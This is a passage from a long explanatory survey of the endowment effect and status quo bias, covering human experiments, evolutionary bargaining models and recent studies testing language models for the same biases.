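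This habit also protects her from money pumps. She gives up her holding only when the whole menu is worth more to her than the holding, after subtracting the cost of self-control. The best item on the menu is worth at least as much alone as the whole menu is, because no other item is present to tempt her. Every swap therefore raises her utility on a fixed scale, as it does under Masatlioglu and Ok's filter.

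The two models still predict different choices. In Barokas's model, adding cake to the menu can make the diner keep her salad even though she would trade it for fruit if fruit were the only alternative. The filter in Masatlioglu and Ok's 2005 model rules this out. Barokas proves that neither model is a special case of the other.

The diner passes up fruit that she likes more than her salad, which is a missed gain of 1 if we compare only the dishes. But once we count the effort of resisting the cake, keeping the salad leaves her 1 better off than going to the buffet.

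## How reluctant people are to trade, and what it costs them

Several of the defenses described so far amount to keeping what one has unless there is good reason to change. People do this far more often than their tastes alone would explain. Experimenters show this by handing out goods at random, so that owners and non-owners have the same tastes on average, and then counting the trades.

### Mugs, chocolate and tokens

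In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989), Knetsch gave each of 76 students a coffee mug. After they filled in a short questionnaire, he offered them a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange for the mug. To accept, a student only had to hold up a piece of paper with the word "trade" on it. A second class of 87 students got the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug. A third class of 55 chose between the two.

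| Starting with | Ended with a mug | Ended with chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 56% | 44% |

Only about 17 of the 163 students in the first two classes traded, though about 82 would have if they had shared the third class's tastes and acted on them.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, set up markets instead. In their first experiment, 22 of 44 Cornell students received a mug that cost $6 at the campus bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. The mugs should end up with the 22 students who value them most. About half of those students already have one, so about 11 mugs should change hands. The same students also traded pens. Before trading mugs or pens, they traded tokens that the experimenters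 would redeem for cash, at a value that varied from student to student.

| Goods | Expected trades | Actual trades |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, three rounds | 33 | 33 |
| Mugs, four rounds | 44 | 9 |
| Pens, four rounds | 44 | 18 |

The tokens show that the students understood the rules and that trading was easy. The number of trades in mugs and pens did not rise with practice. Bargaining doesn't fully explain the students' reluctance either. When a random draw set the price, so that nobody could gain by overstating a value, they still made only 6 of an expected 14.5 trades.

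Most of the reluctance came from sellers. In two further experiments, some students were "choosers", who had no mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price. Choosers and sellers both end up with either a mug or cash. The median seller wanted about $7 for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12 in one experiment and $3.50 in the other. Buyers offered less than choosers, at $2.87 and $2.00 respectively.

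Whether owners lose by refusing to trade depends on how we measure what the mug is worth to them. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that owners do value their mugs more, which means there are fewer trades that would benefit both sides. But if the choosers' price is the better measure, an owner who turns down $6 for a mug worth $3.50 to her misses a gain of $2.50. And if she can't rank the mug against $6, she hasn't missed out on anything she prefers to the mug.

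### When the status quo is only a label

People also favor an option merely because it is described as the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 unpaid students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, some students imagined that they had inherited money and chose among four investments. Others imagined that they had inherited a portfolio already invested mostly in one of the four, which they could change at insignificant cost.

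Across the questions, if a share N of students chose an option when there was no status quo, then roughly

- 0.17 + 0.83 · N chose it when it was the status quo
- 0.83 · N chose it when another option was the status quo.

The result is the same as if 17 percent of the students kept whatever was in place and the rest ignored the label. When two options are otherwise equally popular, 59 percent choose the one labeled as the status quo and 41 percent choose the other.

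In another question, students imagined running a firm that could move between an older office and a better one, with moving costs paid. Those in the older office would pay about 10 percent more rent for the better one, while those in the better office wanted a rent cut of about 22 percent to leave it. If the real difference in value is halfway between, at 16 percent, each group required a gain of about 38 percent of that value before moving, which is close to a trading margin.

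In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, a preregistered study, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias in decisions about a safety budget, an investment portfolio and a college job, but little in the choice of a car's color. They suggest that changing the color of a car on order costs nothing and brings no surprises, whereas someone who changes jobs may have to move house and make new friends. If so, some of the apparent bias is a sensible response to the expense and trouble of switching, which the questionnaire left out.

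### Procedure and experience

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, accept that Knetsch discovered something important but deny that loss aversion explains it. A student may take the gift of a mug as a hint that the mug is the better item, and may not want to hold up a sign in front of the class. When Plott and Zeiler changed the procedure to remove such cues, the difference between the groups largely disappeared.

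The economist John List questioned how far the effect extends to experienced traders. At sports memorabilia shows, he found that ordinary visitors rarely swapped one collectible for another of similar value, while dealers swapped about as often as standard theory predicts. Kahneman and colleagues expect no reluctance to part with goods held for resale, so this result alone fits their account. But in 2004 List got a similar result with mugs and chocolate bars, which the dealers didn't sell. Such comparisons don't show how much of the difference arises because experience removes the reluctance, and how much because people without the reluctance are more likely to become dealers.

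The gap between selling and buying prices also varies with the good. A 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that it is larger for goods that are less like what people ordinarily buy. There is almost no gap for tokens with a fixed cash value.

### Loss aversion or inertia

The usual explanation is loss aversion, the assumption that losses count about twice as much as gains. Gal (2006) argues in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that this assumption is unnecessary. In his view, people change what they have only when they have a motive to, and their preferences are often too vague to give them one. Someone with no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7 would then trade like the mug owner in Mandler's account of incomplete preferences.

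In Knetsch's experiment, only 11 percent of the students with mugs wanted chocolate enough to trade, and only 10 percent of those with chocolate wanted a mug enough. If the others kept what they had only out of inertia, because their preferences were vague, then 79 percent of students had no clear preference between the two.

The explanations make different predictions in some of the cases that Gal discusses.

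| Decision | Loss aversion predicts | Inertia predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a quarter for one from another mint | Either choice | Keep | Over 85% kept it |
| Swap an item for an identical one and a nickel | Swap | Swap | Most swapped |
| Take an even bet to win or lose $100, or do nothing | Refuse | Refuse | Under 2% accepted |
| Divide $100 between a sure 3% return and an even bet to double or lose the stake | Avoid the bet | No special reluctance | Nearly 80% put money on the bet |

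The results for the coin and the divided $100 favor inertia, but both choices were hypothetical. Being asked to divide money that one "wants to invest" may also encourage people to take risks. Gal replies that the students who demanded the most to accept the single bet also put more of the $100 in the safe option, so their attitude to risk seems to have been fairly stable. But he concedes that the result is only consistent with inertia and isn't strong support for it.

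The nickel result comes from a 1998 study by Gretchen Chapman, who also found people less willing to trade when the items were less alike. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* likewise identifies dissimilarity between options as a likely cause of the bias. We would expect this pattern if people keep what they have because they can't compare the options. It also suggests that most owners don't refuse clear improvements. Such refusals would have been hard to explain as protection against money pumps. But defenders of loss aversion also expect people to feel little loss when they swap an item for a nearly identical one, so the effect of similarity doesn't show which explanation is right.

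The choosers' behavior is harder to explain by inertia. They had no status quo to favor, so if their preferences were vague between about $3 and $7, one might expect them to settle near $5. Instead, the price they settled on was close to the buyers'. Loss aversion can account for this if people feel the loss of a mug but not the loss of money they had expected to spend on such things.

A 1994 study by Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes raises another difficulty. They asked people for a range of buying prices and a range of selling prices, and expected the ranges to overlap if vague preferences caused the gap. Instead, the whole buying range tended to lie well below the selling range. Gal answers that the space between the two ranges is the range of vague preference, and that its edges are blurred. This answer is consistent, but it makes inertia hard to test with prices, because a gap of any size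 would fit the explanation.

Kőszegi and Rabin's version of loss aversion, in which expectations set the reference point, has failed a more direct test. It predicts that people will be more willing to trade a good if they know they may be forced to give it up. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) reports market experiments that varied the chance of a forced exchange, and the results uniformly reject this prediction. These results don't count against versions in which the reference point is what people currently hold.

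How well reluctance to trade protects people from money pumps depends on what causes it. Someone who keeps what they have because they can't rank the options is following the rule that blocks the two-step pump with the apple and the orange. But if the reluctance comes from loss aversion, they may still fall for the eight-trade pump, in which every trade offers several small gains for one large loss.

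### Staying in the wrong health plan

Reluctance to switch can affect much larger sums outside the laboratory. Samuelson and Zeckhauser examined the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees in 1986. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43 percent of those who had enrolled by 1979 were in the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23 percent of recent enrollees. Only about 3 percent of employees changed plans in a typical year. Long-standing members may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctors. In the year Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their doctor, 466 of its members moved to it.

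The economist Benjamin Handel studied this kind of inertia at a large firm where premiums changed, and describes the results in a 2014 article for the LSE, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*. Employees who joined in the year when comprehensive insurance became more expensive were much less likely to choose it than those who had joined a year earlier, many of whom now had it as their default and kept it. The groups had about 1,500 people each and were almost identical in other respects, so different needs are unlikely to explain the gap. After allowing for health risks and attitudes to risk, Handel estimates that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

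That figure comes from a model of what employees would otherwise have chosen, with nothing subtracted for the time and trouble of comparing plans. Multiplying it by the number of employees wouldn't give the gain from ending everyone's inertia, because if people who need little care leave a comprehensive plan, its premium may rise for those who remain. For this reason, Handel warns that better information could harm the market.

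Abaluck and Gruber (2022) find in *When Less is More* that the average school district employee in Oregon could save $600 by switching to a cheaper plan. That figure includes losses from poor choices as well as from staying put. Employees who did switch were too likely to pick a plan listed close to their old one on the spreadsheet of options, so inertia can persist even after someone has decided to change.

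### Shares won in a lottery

Health plans are complicated, and people may neglect them. Shares are easier to trade. In India, when investors apply for too many shares in a company's initial public offering, a lottery may decide who gets them. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, studied 1.5 million investors in such lotteries. Once trading begins, winners can sell and losers can buy, so the lottery should soon stop affecting who holds the shares. But winners were significantly more likely than losers to hold them after one month, six months and two years.

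The difference also appeared among investors who traded very actively, so it can't be due only to people who never look at their accounts. Gal's kind of inertia remains a possible explanation, since an active trader may still have no clear view of whether a particular share is worth keeping. The difference shrank with experience, though according to an earlier draft by Anagol and colleagues (2016) it remained even among very experienced investors.

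This shows that many people failed to make a trade they should have made, but not whether the winners should have sold or the losers should have bought. Unlike Handel's estimate, the difference in holdings therefore doesn't directly give a loss per person.

### Who would otherwise have been pumped?

None of these studies includes a trader like the dean. Knetsch's students received one offer each. To measure how much reluctance to trade protected them, he would have had to offer them chocolate for the mug and then the mug back for a small fee. Students who clearly preferred chocolate would have refused the second offer even if they felt no attachment to what they held. Reluctance to trade protects only people who would otherwise have accepted both offers, and the experiments don't measure how many would have.

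The costs are easier to estimate. A habit that costs $2,032 a year would have to prevent about 34 rounds of the dean's $60 pump every year to break even.

The employees in Handel's study also saw their position change even when they kept the same plan. The proof that keeping what you have is safe assumes that the holding itself doesn't change. When the premium rises and the coverage stays the same, a member who does nothing ends up with a souring (a worse version) of last year's plan, without having accepted any trade.

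## Why attachment to possessions can pay in bargaining

If people rarely meet anyone like the dean, protection from money pumps probably isn't why they cling to what they own. Attachment may instead help in ordinary negotiations, because an owner who is reluctant to sell can hold out for a better price. In *Learning to Like What You Have*, Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003) argue that biological or cultural evolution would therefore favor people who overvalue their possessions.

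### Holding out for a better price

In one model of barter, each of two groups owns a different good, and members of one group meet members of the other at random to trade. Everyone does best on a mixed diet, so every meeting offers gains from trade. But what people want can differ from what is good for them. Someone with an attachment of e gets e of extra utility per unit from the good they started with. The two traders agree on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of their gains in utility over having no deal.

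An attached owner minds less if bargaining fails, so the other trader has to offer more. But the owner also keeps too much of their own good, which worsens their diet. Huck and colleagues prove that, starting from no attachment, a small increase in attachment improves the owner's diet overall, however attached the other trader is. If more successful types have more offspring or imitators, the population can't settle at zero attachment. The proof doesn't show that it settles at any particular positive level.

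A simpler case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a good is worth 0 to its owner and b to a buyer, where b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner acts as if the good were worth e, and the price splits the perceived surplus equally. They trade only if b is greater than e, at a price of (b + e)/2. The owner's true average payoff is

∫ₑ¹ (b + e)/2 db = (1 + 2e − 3e²)/4,

which is highest at e = 1/3.

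| Attachment e | Trades lost | Owner's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total surplus | Owner's payoff if the buyer can't perceive e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | One third | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2/3 | Two thirds | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0 |

A little attachment benefits the owner because it prevents only the least valuable trades. With e = 0.1, the price rises by 0.05 in the nine trades out of ten that still take place, a gain of 0.045. The buyers who drop out would have paid less than 0.05 each, so losing them costs the owner only 0.0025. As attachment grows, it drives away buyers who would have paid more, and at e = 2/3 the owner does no better than with no attachment.

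The last column assumes that the buyer believes the owner is unattached and makes a final offer of b/2. The owner refuses any offer below e. Attachment then loses sales without raising the price, so it can benefit the owner only if the buyer perceives it.

Buyers can also be attached to what they pay with. Suppose the buyer acts as if the good were worth f less than it is. The owner's best attachment e is then (1 − f)/3, and the buyer's best f is (1 − e)/3, so each is the best reply to the other when both equal 1/4. Each side gains from being attached, whatever the other does in this range, but when both attachments are 1/4 they lose half of all trades, and each side averages 0.19 instead of the 0.25 it would get if neither were attached.

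### Can the buyer see it?

Huck and colleagues assume that traders recognize each other's attachment, though they expect noisy signals to be enough. They stress that the owner really does value the good more, which makes it easier to convince others than if the owner were bluffing. A sincere preference would also explain why Kahneman's students were still reluctant to trade when a random draw set the price and bluffing was useless.

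Results in related models also depend on what the other side can observe. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004) finds that moderate toughness survives under a broad class of bargaining procedures when opponents observe it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) considers the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In that game, evolution eliminates all toughness unless the proposer directly observes the other's commitment to rejecting low offers. But in a game where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost all the surplus.

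Attachment is less likely to pay when a buyer can easily go to another owner, because the attached owner is then more likely to lose the sale than to get a better price. Huck and colleagues cite anthropological evidence that early trade was mostly face-to-face barter between distant tribes, so traders had little choice of partner.

### Offsetting a second mistake

Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, offer an explanation that works even if nobody perceives the attachment. In their model, attachment compensates for *cursedness*, the failure to consider why the other side wants to trade. People tend to barter away what they least want to keep. A cursed trader overlooks this, so he expects something of average quality and gets something worse.

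Suppose two traders each have a good whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything between 20 and 100. Only the owner knows this value, and each good is worth 1.5 times as much to the other trader. They swap if both agree. If everyone trades only goods worth up to 60 to them, the average good on offer is worth 40 to its owner and 60 to the recipient, so this is the right policy. A fully cursed trader instead expects to receive the average of all goods, which is worth 60 to its owner and 90 to the recipient, and so gives up anything worth less than 90.

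Attachment can correct this error. If a good worth 60 feels worth 90, the cursed trader again stops at 60. The table shows how each type does against unbiased partners.

| Trader | Expected value of the partner's good | How a good worth 60 feels | Trades goods worth up to | Average gain per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 60 | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Cursed only | 90 | 60 | 90 | 2.2 |
| Attached only | 60 | 90 | 20, so never trades | 0 |
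| Both | 90 | 90 | 60 | 5 |

Partly cursed traders need less attachment. Let χ be the degree of cursedness, from 0 to 1, μ the average value of all goods, and μₓ the average value of goods worth at most x. The two biases cancel if a good worth x feels as if it were worth

(1 − χ) · x + χ · x · μ/μₓ.

For a fully cursed trader with a good worth 60, this is 60 · 60/40 = 90. This attachment corrects an error that always makes trade look too attractive, whereas a trading margin protects against errors in either direction.

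If people only bartered, traders with matching biases would do as well as unbiased ones. Frenkel and colleagues add other activities in which the biases do harm, such as trading goods whose quality everyone can see. This gives unbiased people an advantage, and they would take over if each child copied a single parent. But children can inherit traits from two parents, and people can learn different habits from different mentors. When an unbiased newcomer joins a biased population, some of the newcomer's offspring have only one of the two biases and do badly at barter. The population therefore loses its biases only in many small steps that reduce both together. This takes longer the less harm the biases do elsewhere, but only the unbiased type is stable in the end.

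Populations that have long been separate may be at different stages of the process, so this account predicts that those with more attachment on average will also be more cursed. It also predicts no correlation between the two biases within a single population. Frenkel and colleagues leave testing these predictions to future work.

### Respect for possession

Both explanations assume that people trade rather than take what they want. In *The evolution of private property*, Gintis (2007) starts from a world without courts or police and explains the endowment effect as a form of respect for possession. His model is loosely based on the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on contests between animals.

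In Maynard Smith's game, two animals want a territory worth V to each. Hawks always fight. Each animal in a fight has an even chance of winning and suffers harm h on average. Doves retreat from Hawks, and when two Doves meet, one of them, chosen at random, leaves. An animal with the *bourgeois* strategy fights like a Hawk when it is the owner and retreats like a Dove when it is the intruder.

Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, sets out the payoffs. If everyone else is bourgeois and each animal is the owner half the time, a bourgeois animal averages V/2, a Dove V/4, and a Hawk

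V/2 + ½ · (V/2 − h).

The bourgeois strategy is therefore stable when the harm a fight does to each side, h, is more than half the value of the territory, V. If V = 10 and h = 8, a bourgeois animal gets 5 on average against bourgeois opponents, a Hawk gets 3.5 and a Dove gets 2.5. If h = 3, a Hawk gets 6, which is more than the bourgeois animal's 5, so respect for possession is no longer stable. The condition is the same even if animals are rarely owners.

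The opposite convention, in which owners give way to intruders, can be stable against Hawks and Doves under the same condition. Yee suggests that it is rare because everyone would have to keep moving. A survey described in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) found 84 species in which owners prevail and only one in which they give way.

Attachment could be another reason owners win contests with intruders. Gintis's idea, as Fabbri and colleagues explain it, is that losing a possession hurts the owner more than gaining it would please the intruder. Suppose a territory feels worth 20 to its owner and 10 to an intruder, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting does each of them 8 units of harm. The owner expects 20/2 − 8 = 2 from fighting, while the intruder expects 10/2 − 8 = −3. The owner will fight, so the intruder does better to leave.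 The intruder only has to know who got there first and that owners are generally attached to what they have, which is easier than judging how attached a particular seller is.

Some animals defend a possession they have held only briefly. Econlib (2013) quotes Gintis's description of speckled wood butterflies, whose males occupy patches of sunlight to attract mates. An owner always drove off an intruder, even after a few seconds in the patch. When the biologist Nick Davies tricked two males into both acting as owner of the same patch, their contest lasted ten times as long as usual.

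People also seem to respect possession more when fighting is a serious problem. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson had participants control characters who could gather food and fight over it in a virtual world. When the food grew in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win a fight. When it was spread evenly, damaging fights were rare and this pattern didn't appear. In Fabbri and colleagues' experiment, possession led people to coordinate on letting the owner keep the prize, never on having the owner give it up, and they coordinated best when the owner had earned it.

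But fighting off a thief is different from refusing a good offer. Yee adds a *Trader*, who behaves like a bourgeois animal except that two Traders make a sale whenever the intruder values the property more than the owner does. Suppose the property is worth 10 to one of them and 6 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the owner. Two Traders average 5 each, while two bourgeois animals average only 4 because they never trade. Respect for possession can explain why owners resist having things taken from them, but in this model an owner who also turns down fair offers does worse. Refusing might still make sense if the buyer could take the goods without paying.

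### Apes and hunter-gatherers

Gintis also cites an experiment on hamadryas baboons, which have a strong dominance hierarchy. Researchers gave a can of food to a low-ranking baboon and, after five minutes, let in a higher-ranking one that had been watching from the next cage. Within the next half hour, males never took the can from other males. Dominant males took it from subordinate females two thirds of the time. Dominant females did so half the time, and tended to do so only when the difference in rank was three or more. So baboons respect possession to some degree, but rank and sex matter too.

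In *Endowment Effects in Chimpanzees* (2007), Sarah Brosnan, Owen Jones and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would trade a frozen juice bar for a tube of peanut butter, or the reverse. Given a free choice, nearly 60 percent of the chimpanzees took the peanut butter. When the experimenters handed them one food and offered to exchange it for the other, about 80 percent of those with peanut butter kept it, and so did nearly 60 percent of those with juice. If they had decided by taste alone, only about 40 percent would have kept the juice. They showed no such reluctance to trade toys.

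Jones and Brosnan then tested evolutionary predictions about when the effect should appear, as Vanderbilt University (2012) reports. In their 2012 study, chimpanzees were reluctant to trade tools when they could use them immediately to get food, but not when there was no food or it was out of reach. However, in *The Limits of Endowment Effects in Great Apes* (2011), Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans and found the effect for food but not for tools that helped get it.

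The apes may have kept their food because it is hard to hand over something edible, not because they valued it more. They may also have doubted that the experimenter would hand over the other food. Either explanation fits the idea that exchange is risky better than it fits Huck's model, since the experimenter offered a fixed swap and the ape had no price to negotiate.

A study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, suggests that the endowment effect in people depends on how they live. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2014), Coren Apicella and colleagues tested about 90 Hadza, some from isolated camps and some from camps with more contact with markets and tourists. Each participant received one of two similar items at random, such as lighters in different colors, and could exchange it for the other. If possession made no difference, about half should have traded.

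| Group | Share who traded |
|---|---|
| Isolated camps | About half |
| Camps with more market contact | About a quarter |

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all humans inherit a fixed attachment to whatever they hold. It fits a cultural version of Huck's account better, since people who bargain more have more chances to learn that reluctance gets them a better price. But the camps differed in more than bargaining, and nobody assigned people to them at random. John List's finding that experienced dealers trade more readily also counts against the cultural version. Perhaps people learn to guard their possessions after some contact with markets, then learn when to trade more readily as they gain experience.

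### Better terms once, or safety in a series

Getting a better price in one sale does not make someone safe in a series of trades. Huck's traders meet once and then consume what they have. Suppose the professor in the dean's office has the same kind of attachment, and it stays with the good he started with, as it does in the model. Without it, he would pay up to $3, $2 and $1 for the three swaps in his cycle. An attachment of $1 to A lowers the first payment to $2, but it also raises the last to $2, because he now wants A back more. The dean still collects $6 per round, and would do so with any amount of attachment to A, because it adds to the last payment what it takes off the first.

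Attachment protects the professor only if it moves to each new contract as soon as he has it. It then works like a trading margin, and $2 is enough to stop the dean. But the attachment that earns the most in bargaining depends on what buyers will pay. In the earlier example, it is a third of the highest buyer's value. If that value is $3, the best attachment is $1, and the dean still collects $3 per round. If it is $6, the best attachment is $2, and the professor happens to be safe. The best attachment doesn't depend on the size of his cycle, so selection for better prices gives no reason to expect the right margin.

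Frenkel's account comes closer to describing protection across a series of trades. A cursed trader who meets many informed partners keeps giving up goods worth 60 to 90 for goods worth 60 on average, and the right degree of attachment prevents this loss. But the trader loses because the partners have information the trader lacks, whereas the dean's pump works even when the professor knows every contract and every offer in advance. Respect for possession helps even less, since the dean doesn't take anything by force.

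People who act attached to their possessions may not need protection from money pumps. Carmichael and Macleod (2006), in *Welfare economics with intransitive revealed preferences*, show that people with standard preferences sometimes behave as if they had an endowment effect. Their choices can then look cyclic even though they follow a single consistent ranking.

Attachment gets owners a better price when they sell. If it forms quickly, it can also help the other side, because borrowers will pay more to avoid giving an item back. Suppose a mug is worth $3.50 to a shopper and nothing to the shop, and they split the perceived surplus equally, so the price is $1.75. If the shop first lends the shopper the mug for a week, and it comes to feel worth $7, the price rises to $3.50, which is everything the mug was originally worth to the shopper.

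## Status quo, default and endowment biases in language models

Researchers have put many of the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some studies ask a model to choose or trade for itself. Others ask it to predict or act out what a person would do, which tests its knowledge of people more than its own habits. The studies also differ in what they measure.

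| Quantity | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Willingness to swap | Receives one of two items and may exchange it for the other |
| Price gap | Names a selling price for an item it has and a buying price for the same item when it doesn't have it |
| Status quo label | Chooses between options, one of which the text describes as current or as the default |
| Preference for inaction | Either lets something happen or acts to change it |
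| Disposition effect | Trades assets, and tends to sell those that have risen and keep those that have fallen |

A model could have one of these biases without the others. For example, it could favor whatever the text calls "current" and still buy and sell a mug at the same price. The biases would also protect it from money pumps in different ways. A selling price above the buying price works like a trading margin, while the disposition effect makes an agent slow to sell some assets and quick to sell others.

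### Swaps and prices

An early test, *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), told GPT-3.5 to take the perspective of a coin collector who owns one of the only two copies of a rare coin and has just found the other. The role makes the answers hard to interpret, because a collector has reasons to keep rare coins that are unrelated to the endowment effect.

Later studies adapted the standard designs from human experiments. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks a model for the least it would accept for an asset it owns and the most it would pay for the same asset if it didn't own it. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) uses the exchange design, but has the model imitate a member of a small-scale society, such as the Aché, who receives one of two foods and can swap it for the other.

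The endowment effect can reverse when models name their own prices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models asked less to sell an item than they would pay to buy it. This would leave them open to the simplest money pump. Suppose a model would sell a lamp for $4 but would pay $6 for it. A trader buys the lamp for $4 and sells it back for $6, leaving the model with its lamp and $2 less. If the model instead asked $1 more to sell and offered $1 less to buy, both prices would be $5 and it would lose nothing. The prices alone don't show that the pump would work, because a model that saw both trades in one conversation might notice the loss and refuse.

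Models can also turn down clear gains. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept inconveniences, such as a longer wait, for payments of between €0.10 and €1,000. When the models were asked to explain their answers, their explanations often described an offer of money for no wait at all as suspicious. Such suspicion would be useful against a money pump, but it can also lead a model to refuse free money.

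### The status quo label

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) adapted three of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions for a chatbot and tested 1,100 people. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and smaller versions of both to answer as each participant, given that person's demographic details and earlier conversation.

They report the size of each effect as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages and runs from 0 to about 3.14. The table shows results for people who had an easy conversation first. The third column of figures is recalculated from the percentages.

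| Option | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen when the other option was | Effect from these percentages | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 split of a safety budget | 51% | 14% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Moderate-risk investment | 74% | 22% | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Job at College A | 70% | 53% | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The reported effects instead match a comparison between how often people kept the status quo when it was one option and how often they kept it when it was the other. For the investments, 74 percent kept it in one group and 78 percent in the other, so the reported effect is close to zero even though most people in both groups kept the status quo. This measure would show no effect for someone who always kept the status quo and the largest possible effect for someone who always chose College A.

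This makes the results for models hard to interpret. With only a minimal instruction to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 had effects of 1.50 for the budget, 0.15 for the investments and 2.78 for the college jobs. If Pilli and Nallur calculated these the same way as for people, 2.78 means that GPT-4.1 chose the same college almost every time, whichever one was current. If they used the standard comparison, it means that GPT-4.1 almost always chose the current college. The standard comparison seems more likely, because the budget and investment effects both rose to about 2.8 when they prompted the model to be highly susceptible to status quo bias.

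Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models reproduced human biases precisely, partly because GPT-4.1 and the participants both showed an effect for the budget and the jobs but not for the investments. The percentages in the table undermine this, since people showed their largest effect for the investments. GPT-4.1 also wasn't predicting individuals from what they had said, since its predictions got only slightly worse when the researchers replaced participants' replies with random text.

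GPT-5 matched the reported human pattern less well than GPT-4.1 did. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a companion study with 1,648 people, also found that GPT-4 family models matched people better than GPT-5 and several open models did. Newer models may have less status quo bias, or they may only be worse at imitating it.

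One version of these experiments presents the problem alone, with no participant to imitate, which is the closest they come to a model choosing for itself. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version still gave answers that Pilli and Nallur classify as biased. However, these problems date from 1988 and have appeared in many publications, so the models may have learned the expected answers from their training text, as Pilli and Nallur acknowledge.

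### Order, wording and inaction

In the college problem, the current job was always listed first. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first would therefore seem to have a status quo bias.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, including pairs of identical portfolios. Six of the seven models with publicly available weights favored the first of two identical portfolios to some degree. To remove this bias from their other results, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the model's strength of preference. A status quo experiment could do the same by listing the current option first in half of the trials.

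Wording also affects models' choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from models' choices what they would pay for various features. Paraphrasing the questions produced a wide spread of estimates, and describing features positively had a striking effect. A status quo question changes the wording because it has to state which option is current. To isolate the effect of the status quo label, researchers would need several phrasings of the same choice.

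None of this evidence isolates a preference for inaction. In a written experiment, the model has to give an answer either way, so keeping the status quo takes as much action as leaving it. A better test would require action to keep the status quo, such as renewing a contract that would otherwise lapse. A model that favors the status quo would renew the contract, while one that favors inaction would let it lapse. The difference matters in practice because doing nothing does not always preserve what an agent has, as when premiums rose for members of the health plans Handel studied.

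### Selling winners and keeping losers

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built markets in which models traded for themselves. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and was told to maximize its final wealth. Cash earned 5 percent interest per period, and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. The market ran for 20 periods, and then every share was redeemed for 14. Fourteen models took part, in markets with either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies of each of two models.

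Traders were more likely to be net sellers when the last price was above the average price they had paid. The difference was 3.9 percentage points after controlling for differences between traders, rounds and markets, and 3.3 points after also controlling for the traders' forecasts of future prices. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the models show a disposition effect.

The design doesn't rule out that the traders are maximizing wealth by selling overpriced shares. Ouyang and Sui count the original four shares as bought for 14, which is also what a share is worth, so a trader who has only those shares has a "gain" exactly when the market price is too high. Comparing traders in the same market and round who had paid different prices would separate the two explanations.

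Ouyang and Sui say the bias persists across all the models, but there is very little evidence for some of them. When DeepSeek V3 traded only with copies of itself, the price stayed almost exactly at 14, so those traders almost never had a gain to react to. Ouyang and Sui also note that the models' training text includes finance textbooks and accounts of this kind of experiment, and they don't claim to settle whether the models are merely reproducing that text.

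*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on invented assets with names such as "Asset X427" and invented prices and earnings, to reduce the risk of memorization. Models playing a rational investor had a "disposition ratio" of 0.06. The ratio rose only to 0.21 in the most biased role, compared with 1.60 for people.

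Yee and Koh treat 0.06 as almost no disposition effect. But the human figure looks like the rate at which investors sell winners divided by the rate at which they sell losers. On that scale, 1 would mean no effect, and 0.06 would mean that the models sold losers far more readily than winners. On either reading, the models did not hold on to losers as people do. However, the baseline prompt asked for a rational, analytical investor, so the result does not show how the models behave unprompted.

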